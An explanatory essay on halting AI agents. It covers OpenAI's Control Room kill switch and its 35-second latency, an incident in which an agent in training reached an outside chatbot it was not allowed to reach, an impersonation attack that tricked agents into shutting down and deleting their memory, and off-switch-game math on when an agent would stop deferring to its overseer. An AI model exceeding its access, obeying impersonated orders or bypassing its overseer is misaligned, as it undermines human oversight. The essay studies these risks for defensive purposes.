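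In a smaller incident in September, hours passed between the alarm and the halt. Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos* describes how an agent in training reached an outside chatbot, which it wasn't supposed to be able to do. The monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. But the run didn't stop automatically as expected, and staff were unsure whether to stop it. Someone ended it by hand about two and a half hours later.

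The reviewer was already looking and detected the problem quickly. She seems to have lacked a clear trigger for halting the agent, or confidence that the decision was hers. Airlines face a similar problem, but they give their pilots a numerical threshold.

### OpenAI's Control Room

In November 2026, OpenAI announced a central system for stopping models across its research computers. OpenAI's *Control Room* states that the system covers all research *inference*, meaning every use of a trained model to produce output. That includes agents running in training and testing, as well as data processing.

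The *inference engine*, the software that runs the model, enforces the stop. A research job first registers with Control Room and receives an identifying number. The job sends this number to the engine with each request for model output, and the engine checks with Control Room whether the job may continue. If someone has stopped the job, the engine rejects the request, whichever model the job was using.

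A person or a monitoring system can order the stop, according to ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Develops AI Kill Switch For Rogue Models* (2026). OpenAI requires every research job that uses agents to have an approved safety case, a documented argument that the job is safe enough to run.

OpenAI put the control in the inference engines because many researchers write the code for individual jobs and change it often. A stop that relied on this code would fail whenever the code was faulty. There are far fewer inference engines, and their software is more uniform. Diario TI reports that OpenAI also keeps searching for engines started without Control Room, by accident or on purpose.

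OpenAI says the model's output ends at most 35 seconds after a decision to intervene. The Indian Express' *OpenAI’s new kill switch can stop ‘rogue’ AI models in 35 seconds* quotes a more exact statement from the company, which counts the time from when Control Room receives the instruction. The delay exists because engines keep a recent permission for a short time, since checking again for every request would create too much traffic. OpenAI says it is working to reduce the delay to zero.

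During a 35-second stop, an agent that took a step every three seconds could take 11 more steps, and 1,200 such agents could take about 13,000. That is probably acceptable for most research jobs. The larger delay comes before the stop order, while staff decide whether to give it. The September run continued for about two and a half hours after its alert, so a 35-second stop would have changed little if staff had still taken that long to decide. An automatic order from the monitor would have ended the run much sooner.

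If Control Room itself fails, the engines reject every request until it is working again, which engineers call *failing closed*. Disabling Control Room would therefore stop the models instead of letting them run without its control. According to Diario TI, this already applied to all research jobs that used OpenAI's most advanced models when the company made its announcement, and the rest were to follow within days.

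Failing closed suits research because an experiment can usually wait. A dosing program that failed closed would also need a safe state for the pumps, because patients can't wait.

Control Room also leaves the job's code running. The code can't get more output from a model, but it can presumably finish a command it has already started, such as copying a folder. In the machine standard's terms, Control Room stops the model immediately but doesn't completely stop everything around it. OpenAI would still need other ways to cancel credentials and undo changes.

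The system covers research only. OpenAI has other ways of withdrawing its public models but, as Diario TI notes, doesn't state how fast they work. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* adds that the company hasn't published an independent test, the number of jobs it has stopped this way or a figure for false alarms. The design looks sound on paper, but outsiders can't yet verify its speed or reliability.

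### Checking who sent the order

Some agents stop too easily. In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira et al., 2026), researchers interacted for two weeks with agents that had email, chat accounts and access to their own computers. One researcher changed his name in a chat program to match that of an agent's owner, then contacted the agent in a new private channel. The agent took him for its owner and obeyed his instructions to shut down and to delete files that held its memory and settings.

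An escalator's stop button needs no password because a stranger who presses it does little damage and may save a life. Letting strangers stop a hospital's AI agents is riskier. Someone could leave corrections half finished on every ward, or switch off a monitor just before doing something it would have detected. Agents that take orders in ordinary language are particularly exposed, because any message they read could contain an order to stop.

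*Authentication* means checking that an order comes from the person it claims to come from. Anyone can copy a display name, so a *digital signature* is much better evidence. The pharmacist's device holds a secret key, and when she orders a halt, it uses the key to calculate a code, the signature, from the exact text of the order. The control service checks the signature with a matching public key, which can verify signatures but can't make them. If someone alters the order after it is signed, the check fails.

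An attacker could still record a genuine order and send it again the next day. To prevent this, the order includes the time, the job number and a number that the service accepts only once. The service should also check the order itself instead of asking the agent whether the message looks genuine. The agent in the chat channel had to judge this from the conversation and got it wrong.

Authentication can also keep out the right person. If the pharmacist has left her device at home, she cannot use a secure stop to protect the patients. The hospital could set different requirements for different actions. Anyone on the ward could pause the agent for ten minutes, with the pumps held at their last confirmed rates. Ending the job, deleting anything or starting again would require a signed order. A prankster could then do little more than cause a short delay, and a nurse without a key could still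 act in time. The offshore rule divides authority in much the same way.

### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, uses decision theory to examine why an agent would let a person stop it. The agent can carry out an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the person to decide whether to allow it. The agent aims to do what is best for the person but isn't sure what that is.

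Suppose the action is worth +10 to the person with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, and that doing nothing is worth 0. If the agent acts without asking, the average result is

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × (−20) = 4.

If it waits for a perfect overseer, she allows the good action and stops the bad one, so the average is

0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8.

The agent does better by leaving the decision to her, even though acting alone would also be worthwhile on average. But if she approves everything, the bad action goes ahead too, so the average falls back to 4 and the agent gains nothing by asking.

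Most overseers fall somewhere in between. Let *c* be the overseer's catch rate for bad actions and *f* her false-rejection rate for good ones. The average result of waiting for her is then

8(1 − *f*) − 4(1 − *c*) = 4 + 4*c* − 8*f*.

Waiting is better than acting alone only if *c* is more than twice *f*.

| Overseer | *c* | *f* | Average result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect | 100% | 0% | 8 |
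| Stops as often as the intensive-care doctors | 83% | 29% | 5 |
| Approves everything | 0% | 0% | 4 |
| Tired, and stops a few actions almost at random | 5% | 3% | 3.96 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 2 |

The 5% is the rate Anthropic's testers achieved after 50 requests, and the 3% is a guess. At those rates, asking the overseer does slightly more harm than good, even without counting her time. An agent that did this calculation might reasonably stop asking her, which is worrying because a tired overseer may still be the only one it has.

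The average of 8 depends on several strong assumptions. The overseer knows whether the action is good, and consulting her takes no time or effort. Stopping the action works completely and leaves things as they were. If stopping the bad action left damage worth −5, the average would drop from 8 to 7. There is also only one action, so she never gets tired or has to guess where a long sequence is leading.

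The most important assumptions are that the agent wants what is good for the person and is suitably unsure what that is. Ryan Carey argued in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) that an agent can lose its incentive to accept being switched off if its designers get its beliefs or goals wrong.

The same numbers illustrate his point. Suppose the agent wrongly puts the chance of a good result at 99% instead of 80%. It expects 9.7 from acting alone and 9.9 from asking a perfect overseer, a gain of only 0.2. If asking lowers the payoff by 0.5, the agent will act without her. At the true 80%, acting alone is worth 4 and asking would have been worth 7.5. The agent is least inclined to ask when it is confidently mistaken, so the software around it should make it wait for an answer, regardless of how much it expects to gain from asking.
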